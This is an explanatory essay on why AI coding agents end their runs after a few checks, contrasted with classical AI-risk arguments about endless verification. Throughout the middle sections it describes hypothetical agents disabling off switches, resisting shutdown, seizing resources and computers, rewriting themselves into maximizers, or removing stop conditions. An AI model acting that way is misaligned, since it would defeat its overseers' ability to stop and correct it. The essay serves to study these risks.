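# Why AI models stop when a task is done instead of endlessly making sure

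## What does it mean for an AI model to finish a task and stop?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Software companies now combine these models with software that lets them open files, run programs and search the web. The combination is called an agent, which here means a language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop until the run ends. Programming is the largest use of agents. It made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models. Most of what people know about how agents stop therefore comes from agents that write and repair code.

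Today's AI agents usually run a few checks, report and stop. Earlier writers on AI risk argued instead that a machine with even a modest goal could never be quite sure that it had succeeded, so it would keep checking and gathering resources to push its chance of success towards certainty.

### Tokens, tools and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that each token is a number that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one entry, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

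That procedure has no natural end, so developers add tokens to the vocabulary that don't stand for words. One of them is the end-of-turn token, which a model outputs to end its message and, in an agent loop, usually the run. In the format OpenAI has published for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, token 200002 marks the end of the model's reply and token 200012 marks a request to call a tool. The surrounding software stops generating text at either token. It then gives the user the answer after the first, or runs the tool and calls the model again after the second.

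A model stops by generating output that ends its run. After a coding agent's tests pass, "run them again" and "write the report and finish" are both possible continuations of the text. Each has some probability, and the run ends when the model generates the second.

A harness is the ordinary software around a model that runs its tool calls and can stop the model. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call. Codex resends the whole history with each query, and the model does no work on the task between queries.

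In this loop, each further step happens only if the model makes another tool call, so an agent would have to keep making calls forever to keep checking forever. The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, so finishing takes no special restraint. But the loop also leaves plenty of room to continue (Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers), so the design alone doesn't explain why models finish early.

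The continuation a model favours depends on its training, which usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of human writing, such as books, websites and program code. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of an assistant answering requests. OpenAI advises people who prepare such examples for gpt-oss to close each one with the "finished" token, so each example also shows the model how to end an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. For a coding agent, the score can be as simple as whether its repair passes the tests.

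### Who ended the run?

A run can end because the model ends it, the harness cuts it off, or a person steps in. Only a run that the model ended shows where the model stops on its own. If the harness cuts the model off at step 80, we learn only that the model would have continued past that point, whether for one more step or ten thousand.

Developers need to tell these endings apart, so the software records them. Anthropic's documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the codes that come back with every reply from Claude. One code means that the model completed its response naturally. Others mean that the reply hit a length limit or filled the context window, which is the most text a model can take in and produce at once. A harness can add other limits. Anthropic's harness for building agents on Claude lets a developer cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent.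 Without a cap, the loop runs until Claude finishes, which Anthropic considers fine for a well-defined task but liable to run long on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase". Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, similarly lets developers stop an agent after a set number of steps or when it calls a particular tool, or leave it running until it finishes by itself.

On ordinary repair tasks, coding agents seldom run into limits on steps or text. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 80 steps per task, and 98.5% of runs with no lasting obstacle finished within that limit. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) found that only 1–4% of successful repairs by five models, depending on the setting, had hit one of these limits. So when an agent can complete a task, the model usually ends the run itself.

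People interrupt more often than that. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, newer users interrupted about 5% of the agent's stretches of work and experienced users about 9%. Most of these interruptions had little to do with the agent working for too long. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". This suggests that people stopped the agent for doing too much in roughly one stretch of work in a hundred, and that estimate is probably too high because it also counts interruptions for slowness.

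A model sometimes stops before its task is finished. When Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Other stops were to clarify a vague request (13%), to get a missing password or other access (12%), or to get approval before acting (11%). The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but because so many stops are questions, that figure doesn't show how long Claude takes to judge a result good enough.

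The harness also determines what counts as an ending. In Claude's loop, a reply with no tool call ends the run. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the agent has to call a special completion tool, and the harness cuts it off after three plain-text replies in a row. The same words could therefore be recorded as the model's own stop in one experiment and as a forced stop in another. Some harnesses also check whether the task is done before letting the model stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of Claude Code, describes a command that lets the user set a condition for completion. Each time Claude tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends Claude back to work if it isn't met, until the condition holds or Claude runs out of permitted tries. A long run under that command reflects the user's condition at least as much as Claude's inclination to continue.

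### One failing test

The example from here on is a small job. A programmer has a project in which one automated test fails, and tells a coding agent to fix it.

Anthropic's documentation describes almost exactly this case. On the first pass through the loop, the agent runs the tests and sees the failures. On the second, it opens the faulty file and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth, it reports in one sentence that it has fixed the bug and that the tests now pass. It makes no tool call with that sentence, so the loop ends after the agent has checked its repair once.

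That is a teaching example, and real runs are less tidy. Cim and colleagues had agents work on real bug reports, saved the code after every step, and later ran the official tests on each saved version. This showed at which step the code first became correct and how many more steps the agent took before it stopped. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, first had a correct repair at a median of step 9 and then continued for a median of 10 more steps. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, also had a correct repair at step 9 and continued for 6 more. About half of Luna's extra steps were checks, and the rest were mostly reading more code and tidying up. Laguna-XS.2, a weaker model, continued for 57 more steps.

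So "runs the tests once or twice and stops" describes the general pattern correctly, though the count is somewhat low. The programmer's agent in our example can see the test it has to fix. The agents in that study had more reason for doubt, because they couldn't see the official tests and had to work out from their own evidence whether the bug was gone.

An agent that endlessly made sure on such a job would keep working after the repaired test passed. Some tests pass or fail partly by luck, so it would run the test a few thousand more times. The computer might be faulty, so it would rent other machines and repeat the runs there. A colleague might undo the repair by accident tomorrow, so it would start copies of itself to watch the file. These steps make sense if the only thing that counts is the probability that the test is fixed and stays fixed, since each step raises that probability a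 little, but no number of steps raises it to one.

A high count of reruns is not enough to show that an agent is endlessly making sure. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes a run in which the agent repeated one set of tests 22 times and another test 18 times, without changing the code in between, until it ran out of steps and failed the task. The agent was stuck and had no finished repair to be unsure about. Making sure begins after success, and it would be endless if the agent treated every remaining doubt, however small, as a reason to check again. Laguna took its 57 extra steps after succeeding, and then it stopped.

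### Four kinds of stopping that look the same

Suppose the agent repairs the test, sees it pass twice, and stops. The log is consistent with at least four different stopping rules (conditions under which an agent ends its work).

The agent may have stopped because the result was good enough. It had a standard, say two clean runs, and once the code met it, the agent had no reason to seek more certainty. It would decline a third run even if the run took no time or compute. To make it check more, someone has to raise the standard. The Claude Code command that sends the agent back to work does this from outside, and Anthropic recommends it because Claude then doesn't have to decide for itself what is "good enough" and perhaps stop too early.

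Or the agent may have seen some value in a third run, but not enough to justify the time or money it would take. When the test suite is fast and little is at stake, the two rules produce the same log. They lead to different behavior when checks take very little time or money, or when mistakes are very serious, because an agent that weighs these factors will then check more. If checks took no time or money and the stakes were high enough, it would behave much like the agent that classical theory described.

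A deadline could also explain why the agent stopped. The programmer may have told it to stop after two attempts, or it may have been close to the end of its allowance and finished before reaching it. This differs from the harness cutting the agent off, because the model still writes its own last message and the log records a natural ending. If the deadline was the reason, the agent would have kept checking if given more room. Instructions often combine a deadline with a standard. Anthropic's sample instruction for its command asks for a web page score of 90 or above and tells the agent to stop after five tries.

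The fourth possibility is habit. In the text a model learned from, a passing test may very often come just before a short report and an ending, so the model produces both without applying any standard or weighing whether to continue. One sign of habit is that a detail that shouldn't matter changes when the model stops. Anthropic warns programmers that if their software inserts a line of user text after every tool result, Claude sometimes ends its turn with an empty reply of two or three tokens. Anthropic attributes this to Claude following the pattern in the conversation, where the user speaks after each tool result. The extra line changes neither the task nor the effort needed to continue. This is not a controlled experiment, and programmers can avoid the malfunction by leaving the line out, but it is a fairly clear example of a model stopping for a reason unrelated to whether the work is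 done.

The four kinds can also produce one another. If training penalized long runs, the model might learn a habit of checking briefly. It might then check about as much as an agent that weighed the benefit of each check against the time and effort involved, although it does no such weighing when it runs. Its stops would look sensible wherever that tradeoff resembled the one in training. But if checks took no time or effort, or if lives depended on the failing test, an agent that weighed the tradeoff would start checking more, while the agent with the habit would still run its tests twice and write its report.

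## Why did classical theory expect an agent to keep making sure?

An agent that weighs the benefit of each check against its downsides will check more as those downsides shrink. Between 2008 and 2017, several writers on AI risk considered the extreme case, in which checking has no downside and the agent is clever enough to keep thinking of new checks. They concluded that the agent would never stop checking.

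The classical model of an agent came from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

### Chess, coffee and the off switch

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would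 help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, which its utility function doesn't penalize.

The chess robot's goal has no natural end, since there is always another game to win. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same argument with a goal that does have one. His 2016 Scientific American essay, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. As Russell (2017) put it on a slide, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot would have this incentive even if nobody built in a wish to survive.

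Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

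In the coffee example, the robot guards its off switch because somebody might press it before the coffee arrives. Once the coffee is delivered, the robot no longer has that reason, unless it still has something left to do. Bostrom argued that it would still have something to do, and so did Nate Soares, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk.

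### Paperclips and the cauldron

Bostrom's first version is in a footnote to the 2012 paper. An agent with the goal "to make 32 paperclips" makes them. It could then use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and fix any that don't. Then it could run another batch of tests in case the first batch was mistaken, and then another. Each batch would be worth much less than the one before, but the agent would keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

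The better-known version is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a machine is told to make exactly one million paperclips. Bostrom argues that the machine can't rule out having hallucinated making them or having false memories of it, so it would "quite possibly" always assign a higher expected utility to continuing than to halting. People tend to omit the "quite possibly" when they retell the argument. For example, *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, describes an agent with ten paperclips for which becoming more certain is always more valuable than stopping.

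Soares illustrated this with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. In a talk at Google that he published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he treats the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and that picks actions with a high expected score. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability. It fetches more water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. The broom can raise its expected score this way even though the design looks safe, with a maximum score of 1 and no extra points for extra buckets.

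In both examples, let *U* be the value of success and *p* the probability of success if the agent stops now. Suppose one more action would raise that probability by *e*.

- Stopping is worth *p* × *U*.
- Continuing is worth (*p* + *e*) × *U*.
- Continuing is therefore better by *e* × *U*.

That difference is positive however small *e* is. A maximizer only ranks the options, with no threshold below which a gain is too small to pursue, so stopping ranks second. Multiplying or dividing *U* by a million doesn't change the ranking, so the argument applies to modest goals as well as grand ones.

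A check raises the chance of success only through what the agent does with the result. (Bostrom notes more generally, in another footnote, that information has no value if it will never change a decision.) So *e* is the probability that a fault remains, times the probability that the check finds it, times the probability that the agent can then fix it. Suppose the agent starts with Soares's 99.9% confidence, *U* is 1, a check catches nine faults in ten, and the agent can repair whatever it finds. The first check is worth 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. If it finds nothing, the remaining doubt falls to about 0.01%, and a second check that is just as good at catching what the first one missed is worth about 0.00009. The third is worth a tenth of that. The agent would still run every check it could, even though all of them together are worth no more than 0.001.

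A person would soon find this checking absurd and stop, but even a machine clever enough to doubt its own memory might not. Soares argues that people get bored with searching for better actions, while a program doesn't and can search forever. Bostrom appeals to his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. He uses "intelligence" for skill at choosing means. A cleverer paperclip-maker would understand that its owner thinks 32 checked paperclips are enough, but this would change its behavior only if its utility function depended on what the owner thinks.

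### From more checks to more resources

The example above assumed that every new check catches most of what the earlier ones missed, but repeating the same check usually won't do that. If a test gives the same result every time, running it again reveals nothing, and a camera with a blind spot will keep missing the same things. To keep *e* above zero, the agent needs checks that differ from the ones it has already run, such as new instruments, a second computer to guard against a fault in the first, or an independent system to look for errors in its reasoning. All of these take resources. Bostrom adds in a parenthesis that the agent would keep acquiring more resources so that it could keep testing.

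An agent can also use resources to protect a success it has already achieved. In an interview with Nautilus, *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), Soares said that flooding the workshop is a good way to be extra confident that the cauldron is full "(and stays full)". If an agent also cares about tomorrow's water level, backups and defenses are worth having even when it is certain about today's.

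How far this goes depends on how much effort it takes to get resources. Bostrom expected it to take very little for a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human. Once it could build a space probe that copies itself, one launch would in time bring in much of the reachable universe. He argued that even an agent that cared only about one small region of space would then have reason to harvest everything else, to calculate better and to build stronger defenses around the region. It could continue indefinitely, even as the benefit of each addition fell steeply.

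The argument therefore leads to two predictions, that the agent never halts and that it acquires resources to check better. Either could be true without the other. Suppose the coding agent that repaired the failing test runs on a single computer with no network connection. It could re-examine its repair forever without acquiring anything. Now suppose its goal is for the test to pass at midnight, and it doesn't care what happens afterward. It might rent a thousand machines beforehand and shut down a minute after midnight.

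Most of the danger lies in the second prediction. An agent that only reruns tests wastes electricity, and one participant in the reading group's discussion objected that nobody would pay the bill for such an indecisive maximizer. That objection is fair against the first prediction alone but weaker against the two together, because an owner who cuts the power could prevent success, and an agent good at acquiring resources could prepare for that. In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. Soares considered that realistic for a system that models its surroundings well enough to recognize that a shutdown would lower its score.

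### Six premises

The conclusion follows only if several things are true of the agent and its situation. Bostrom's footnote states some of them: the agent maximizes expected utility, acquiring resources has "no relevant cost", and no alternative action is better. The rest are implicit in the examples.

1. The agent maximizes expected utility. Omohundro offered a reason to expect this, in a 2008 talk that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. According to a theorem in economics, any agent that doesn't behave like a maximizer is open to losses of this kind. A system that could rewrite itself would therefore remove such flaws, if doing so wasn't too expensive. Bostrom was less convinced about a related flaw, beliefs that break the rules of probability.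 An agent that never meets anyone who exploits its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them, he wrote, and saves effort. Soares's broom isn't a strict maximizer either. He calls its procedure "sorta-argmax", because it looks for a relatively high score in the time available. If "relatively high" allowed the broom to settle for a score within a thousandth of the best, it could stop at 99.9%. The argument needs an agent that takes even tiny improvements, which a satisficer (an agent that accepts the first option that is good enough by a set standard) would not do.

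2. Its goal is a state of the world. The broom's score depends on the water in the cauldron, and the broom's evidence about the water is never perfect, so some doubt always remains. Omohundro contrasts this with a chess robot built to maximize the number in an internal register that counts its wins. That robot could skip the chess and increase the number. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from MIRI, draws the same line. Its authors had in mind a future system whose utility function values states of affairs, and they expressly set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal was to maximize expected reward. For the coding agent, the difference is between a goal that the bug is gone and a goal of sending the user a report that says so.

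3. Continuing costs the agent nothing. If each check has a cost *c*, counted in the same units as *U*, the agent continues only while *e* × *U* is greater than *c*. In the worked example *e* shrinks tenfold with each check, so even a very small fixed cost would end the checking after a handful of rounds. But the cost has to figure in the agent's own utility function. The electricity bill goes to the owner, and a maximizer that gives no weight to the owner's money will ignore it. Bostrom allowed that agents without cheap technology may often find it not worth investing anything to acquire more resources.

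4. Some available action always raises the probability of success. This is a stronger assumption than saying that the agent is never certain. There must also be something it can do about the remaining doubt, and doing it must help more than it harms. Another bucket might crack the cauldron. A programmer's agent that keeps tidying up a correct repair might break it, and at some point the chance of doing so will exceed the chance that anything was wrong. From then on, stopping is the action with the highest probability of success.

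5. The agent has no competing goal. Soares wrote out a few of the terms that Mickey left out of the broom's score: minus 10 if the workshop floods, minus a million if someone gets killed, plus 0.2 if it's funny. Suppose that another bucket adds 0.0001 to the chance that the cauldron is full and 0.001 to the chance of a flood. With Mickey's real values the bucket gains 0.0001 and loses 0.01, and the broom puts it down. This rules out more buckets, though not every way of making sure. The broom could still measure the water level over and over, unless it had something better to do with its time. A second task would give it something better to do, and this is probably the most ordinary reason why people stop checking.

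6. The agent is able to find such actions. Omohundro's chess robot considers hiring tutors and robbing banks. A chess program that searches only through legal moves will never come across either, however deep it searches, because they aren't among its options. Bostrom expected an agent to become likelier to recognize useful means as its intelligence rises, and Soares said the same about ways of avoiding a shutdown. For ordinary rechecking this premise is easy to meet. For acquiring resources on a large scale it demands a great deal.

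### What the authors claimed about the systems of their own time

Omohundro made the broadest claim. In the 2008 talk he said that nearly all AI systems, including every one that had come up at the conference, would converge on the same design once they were "sufficiently powerful", whether they were built with neural networks or theorem provers. They would do so "through the process of learning and self-improvement", so he was describing what these systems would become. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical post on a Utrecht University blog, overlooked this condition and took the paper to be about AIs of the kind that already existed. That reading is understandable because Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, was still writing that chess robots "should be self-protective".

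The others were more cautious. Bostrom said he would focus mainly on a hypothetical superintelligence. Russell thought there were probably decades to plan for superintelligent machines. When Nautilus asked Soares whether the narrow AI systems of 2018 could endanger us, he answered "Not today". He also expected that engineers would have to build a general reasoner on purpose, and that a narrow system wouldn't turn into one during everyday operation.

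Soares also distinguished goals written by hand from goals that come from training. Mickey writes the broom's scoring function himself. Developers who train a system by rewarding good behavior can't write its goals directly, and Soares expected the resulting goals to match only loosely what the training rewarded. He compared this to natural selection, which selected only for genetic fitness and produced people who use birth control. The cauldron argument therefore describes what follows if a powerful system maximizes the probability of some outcome. It doesn't show that training a system to fill cauldrons, or to repair code, would produce such a maximizer.

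None of these writers said how capable a system must be to count as "sufficiently powerful", so the theory is hard to test against any particular machine. The two predictions require different levels of ability, though. Robbing a bank or launching a probe takes abilities that no program had in 2008. When a test passes partly by luck, running it a third time takes almost no ability, and today's coding agents can do it with a single tool call. If such an agent stops after two runs, lack of ability is a poor explanation, and one of the other five premises has probably failed.

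## Would a bounded goal or a "good enough" target make an agent stop?

An engineer who accepts the classical argument can try to break one of its premises by giving the agent a goal or decision rule that makes stopping the best option. Researchers have proposed several such designs, and most of them work for a simple agent with a simple job. But an agent clever enough to rewrite itself or build other agents may find a way around them.

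### A cap on utility

The simplest fix is to limit how much the agent can gain. An agent that values every extra paperclip always has a reason to make another. Under a capped goal, a repaired test is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and nothing is worth more than 1.

Soares's broom had a bounded goal and still flooded the workshop, because an agent can keep raising its probability of success even when the goal is capped. The AI Alignment Forum's reference page *soft optimizer* makes the same point with an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. It would turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that made it slightly more likely that at least one car was pink.

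The cap still does some good, because it makes the agent turn down dangerous gambles. Suppose an agent with no cap has made a million paperclips and sees a plan with a 1% chance of producing a trillion and a 99% chance of losing everything. On average the plan yields 10 billion paperclips, so the agent takes it. Now suppose a capped agent is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. No plan can add more than 0.001 to its score. If seizing a data center to run more checks carries even a 1% chance that people will shut the agent down and undo its work, the plan loses on average about ten times what it could gain. But the agent still has no reason to turn down an improvement that carries no risk to it, such as running the test once more. If it were so powerful that nobody could stop it, seizing the data center would carry no such risk either.

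### A probability target

If the problem is that the probability can always go higher, the designer can say how high is enough, for example "achieve this with at least 99% probability".

*A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the apparent problem that the agent can never be fully certain that it is 99% certain, because it would have to check its own confidence, then check that check, and so on. The post answers that the agent can stop once it is 99% certain, even if it doesn't know that it is. The program stores the agent's confidence as a number, and a line of code ends the run when that number passes 0.99, whether or not the agent has any beliefs about its own beliefs.

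I think this answer stops the regress, but it leaves open where to put the threshold, and readers of the post found problems with both options. The line of code could go in the program's main loop, outside the agent's goal. An agent that didn't know about the line would stop when the condition held. But an agent that knew about it and still wanted the highest possible probability would have a reason to work around it, and would probably remove it if it rewrote its own code. Alternatively, the threshold could be part of the utility function, so that the agent wanted to keep it. But then the agent would value its own confidence, and it can be easier to become 99% confident by avoiding bad news than by repairing the code.

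A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) described an odd version of this second problem. If an agent must reach its threshold and never fall below it again, it would stop once it got there, but by blinding itself or switching itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate. Its owner is unlikely to want it to stop for that reason.

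The harness of a coding agent like Codex doesn't store a number for the agent's confidence, so a developer who wants a 99% standard has to write it into the instructions or have something else judge the result.

### Satisficers

According to a reader's comment under *Superintelligence 12*, the economist Herbert Simon observed that people use rules of thumb to find a good enough answer, then move on to the next problem, rather than optimizing. Simon called this satisficing. An artificial satisficer would have a utility function like a maximizer's but would accept any action whose expected utility reached a set level.

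Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

His argument against relying on such an agent starts from an inequality. Let *U* be the agent's utility function and E its expected value:

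E(*U*, if a maximizer of *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, if a satisficer of *U* exists)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So a maximizer could carry out any plan that would reach the satisficer's target, or a better one. If the plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximizer is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very well-designed rules prevent this.

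The post's title claims more than the inequality supports. Several participants objected that a satisficer already above its target has no need to change anything. The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer would be acceptable to the satisficer, not that it would want to become one. Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not be enough to reach the target, and another participant, BruceyB, gave an example.

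Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he offers her 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is good enough. Her expected result is therefore the average of 8 and 9, which is 8.5, below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and take the 10, for an expected result of 9. So before the toss, Sally's best move is to turn herself into a maximizer.

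This works because Sally makes one choice at a time. If she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that chooses whole plans would often behave like a maximizer anyway. I think that is too strong, because such a satisficer still has no preference among the plans that reach its target.

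That indifference is the more serious weakness. Suppose the programmer's coding agent has a target of 95%. It can meet that target by reporting after two clean runs, but also by running the test a thousand times or building a maximizer to look after the file. *Soft optimizer* notes that a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success also meets a target of 0.95. The page describes satisficing as consistent under reflection but not stable, because a satisficer would accept building another satisficer but may just as readily build a maximizer. One of Armstrong's commenters was more worried about a satisficer building a helper that keeps gathering resources after the satisficer's own target is met.

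A satisficer's behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. If it considers the easiest options first and takes the first that is good enough, it will reach "write the report" long before "design a maximizer". That agent would stop on any job where a small effort is enough. It becomes risky when every small effort falls short, as with a target of 99.99% on a test whose result depends partly on luck, or a job like curing a cancer.

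Another participant suggested moving the limit inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. This fixes a defect in Armstrong's satisficer, which would accept a one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips because the expected number is 10. The revised agent would refuse that gamble. But it is a maximizer with a capped goal, so it has the same problem as the car painter.

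### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design that chooses at random among the good options. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, which Taylor calls γ and which might give each action the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps only the top part of the distribution, and picks from that part at random. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, keeps the top 10%.

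In this invented example, a thousand programmers have each fixed the failing test and are deciding what to do next. The last two columns give the probability that each kind of agent chooses the action.

| Next action | Chance the repair holds | Share of programmers | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test once and report | 99% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Run the test three times and report | 99.5% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
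| Run every test, get a review, report | 99.9% | 9.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Seize other people's computers to keep checking | 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

If the last action does 1,000 units of damage and the others do none, the average damage is 1 unit for the programmers, 10 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer.

Taylor proved that this ratio is the worst possible. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of acting on γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. In the first case, discarding nine tenths of the distribution makes each remaining action ten times as likely, so expected harm can rise at most tenfold. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. According to MIRI, quantilizing is also the optimal strategy among those that keep expected harm within this limit.

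This also partly answers Armstrong's point that building a maximizer can be an excellent way to satisfice, since it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people very rarely build maximizers, the base distribution γ gives that action a tiny probability, and a 0.1-quantilizer takes it with at most ten times that probability.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ, and in the simplest version it can stay there. If 1 state in 100 gives a false reading, the paper's formula puts the best δ at 1 − √0.01, or 0.9. An agent that sought the single highest reading could easily end up in a faulty state forever, but the quantilizing agent's average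 loss is close to zero when the share of faulty states is small.

The quantilizer in the table stops because it imitates programmers, and they stop. If γ instead gave equal probability to everything the agent could do, the quantilizer would have no human restraint to imitate. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes a quantilizer with this kind of even distribution, among other decision rules.

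Even a good γ can fail if the agent quantilizes repeatedly. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent loop is a long series of choices. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, and one programmer in ten would take each step, independently of the others. One programmer in a thousand would complete the plan. If each step also ranks highest among the options at that point, a 0.1-quantilizer takes all three with certainty. It is then 1,000 times as likely as a programmer to complete the plan, although it is only 10 times as likely to take any single step. Choosing a whole plan at once would restore the original bound of 10, but the designer would then need a γ over whole plans. Quantilizing also limits the agent's usefulness. *soft optimizer* notes that a quantilizer would seem to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable in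 the normal course of events.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* outlines a later research program, which it describes as a complement to quantilizers. It calls for much more work on agents that don't maximize any objective function.

### Deadlines

The designs so far change how the agent chooses, but a designer can also change the goal by limiting it in time. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to improve her own mind or hoard resources first, since that would only delay the milk.

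Gallow uses such cases to distinguish what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. He also doubts the common reply that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia would face only minor drawbacks is already assuming something about her desires.

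The milk example is convincing only until Sia delivers the milk. Afterward, she might wonder whether she really delivered it. If she discovers that she left it at the wrong house, she can still bring another quart, and because her goal is to deliver it "as soon as possible", a late delivery is better than an even later one. Sia therefore has a reason to keep checking, and since she no longer needs to hurry, she also has a reason to gather resources for better checks.

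"Within ten minutes" is a safer instruction. When the time is up, Sia has either delivered the milk or failed, and nothing she finds out can change that. She then gains nothing from another check, but she also has no reason to prefer stopping, so the designer would want to add a small penalty for checking. Before the deadline, she still has reason to make as sure as she can. She can do little checking in ten minutes if she works at human speed, but more if she is a very fast machine.

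A goal that repeats can give an agent a reason to stop checking, which is one advantage over a goal of finishing "as soon as possible". Take a factory agent that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. After thousands of recounts, the chance of an error in this year's total is minute, but seizing more resources for another recount could provoke people into shutting the factory down, which would ruin next year's total. That reason to stop depends on people being able to interfere, so it weakens as the agent becomes more powerful. And because there is always a next year, the agent has a permanent reason to keep itself running, whereas Sia's reason ends after ten minutes.

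### Competing goals and penalties on impact

The factory agent stops recounting because it has something to lose. An agent with several goals would usually have something to lose as well.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argue that extra goals are more likely to make matters worse. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy but their desire to improve the world is not, so a person with both desires can't be fully satisfied. If an AI had many goals and could never be certain it had achieved one of them, that one would be enough to make it want the universe's remaining resources for more checks. The more complicated its goals, the more likely it is that one of them is like this.

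This holds if the goals don't conflict. A broom whose score also included Mickey's penalty for a flood would not add the extra bucket. The result depends on whether the agent has any goal that penalizes side effects, and a designer could try to add one.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write such a goal as

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

Here *u* is the value of doing the job, which is capped. *R* measures how much the AI changes the world, compared with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. Without the cap, the AI could accept a huge penalty in exchange for a still larger gain in *u*.

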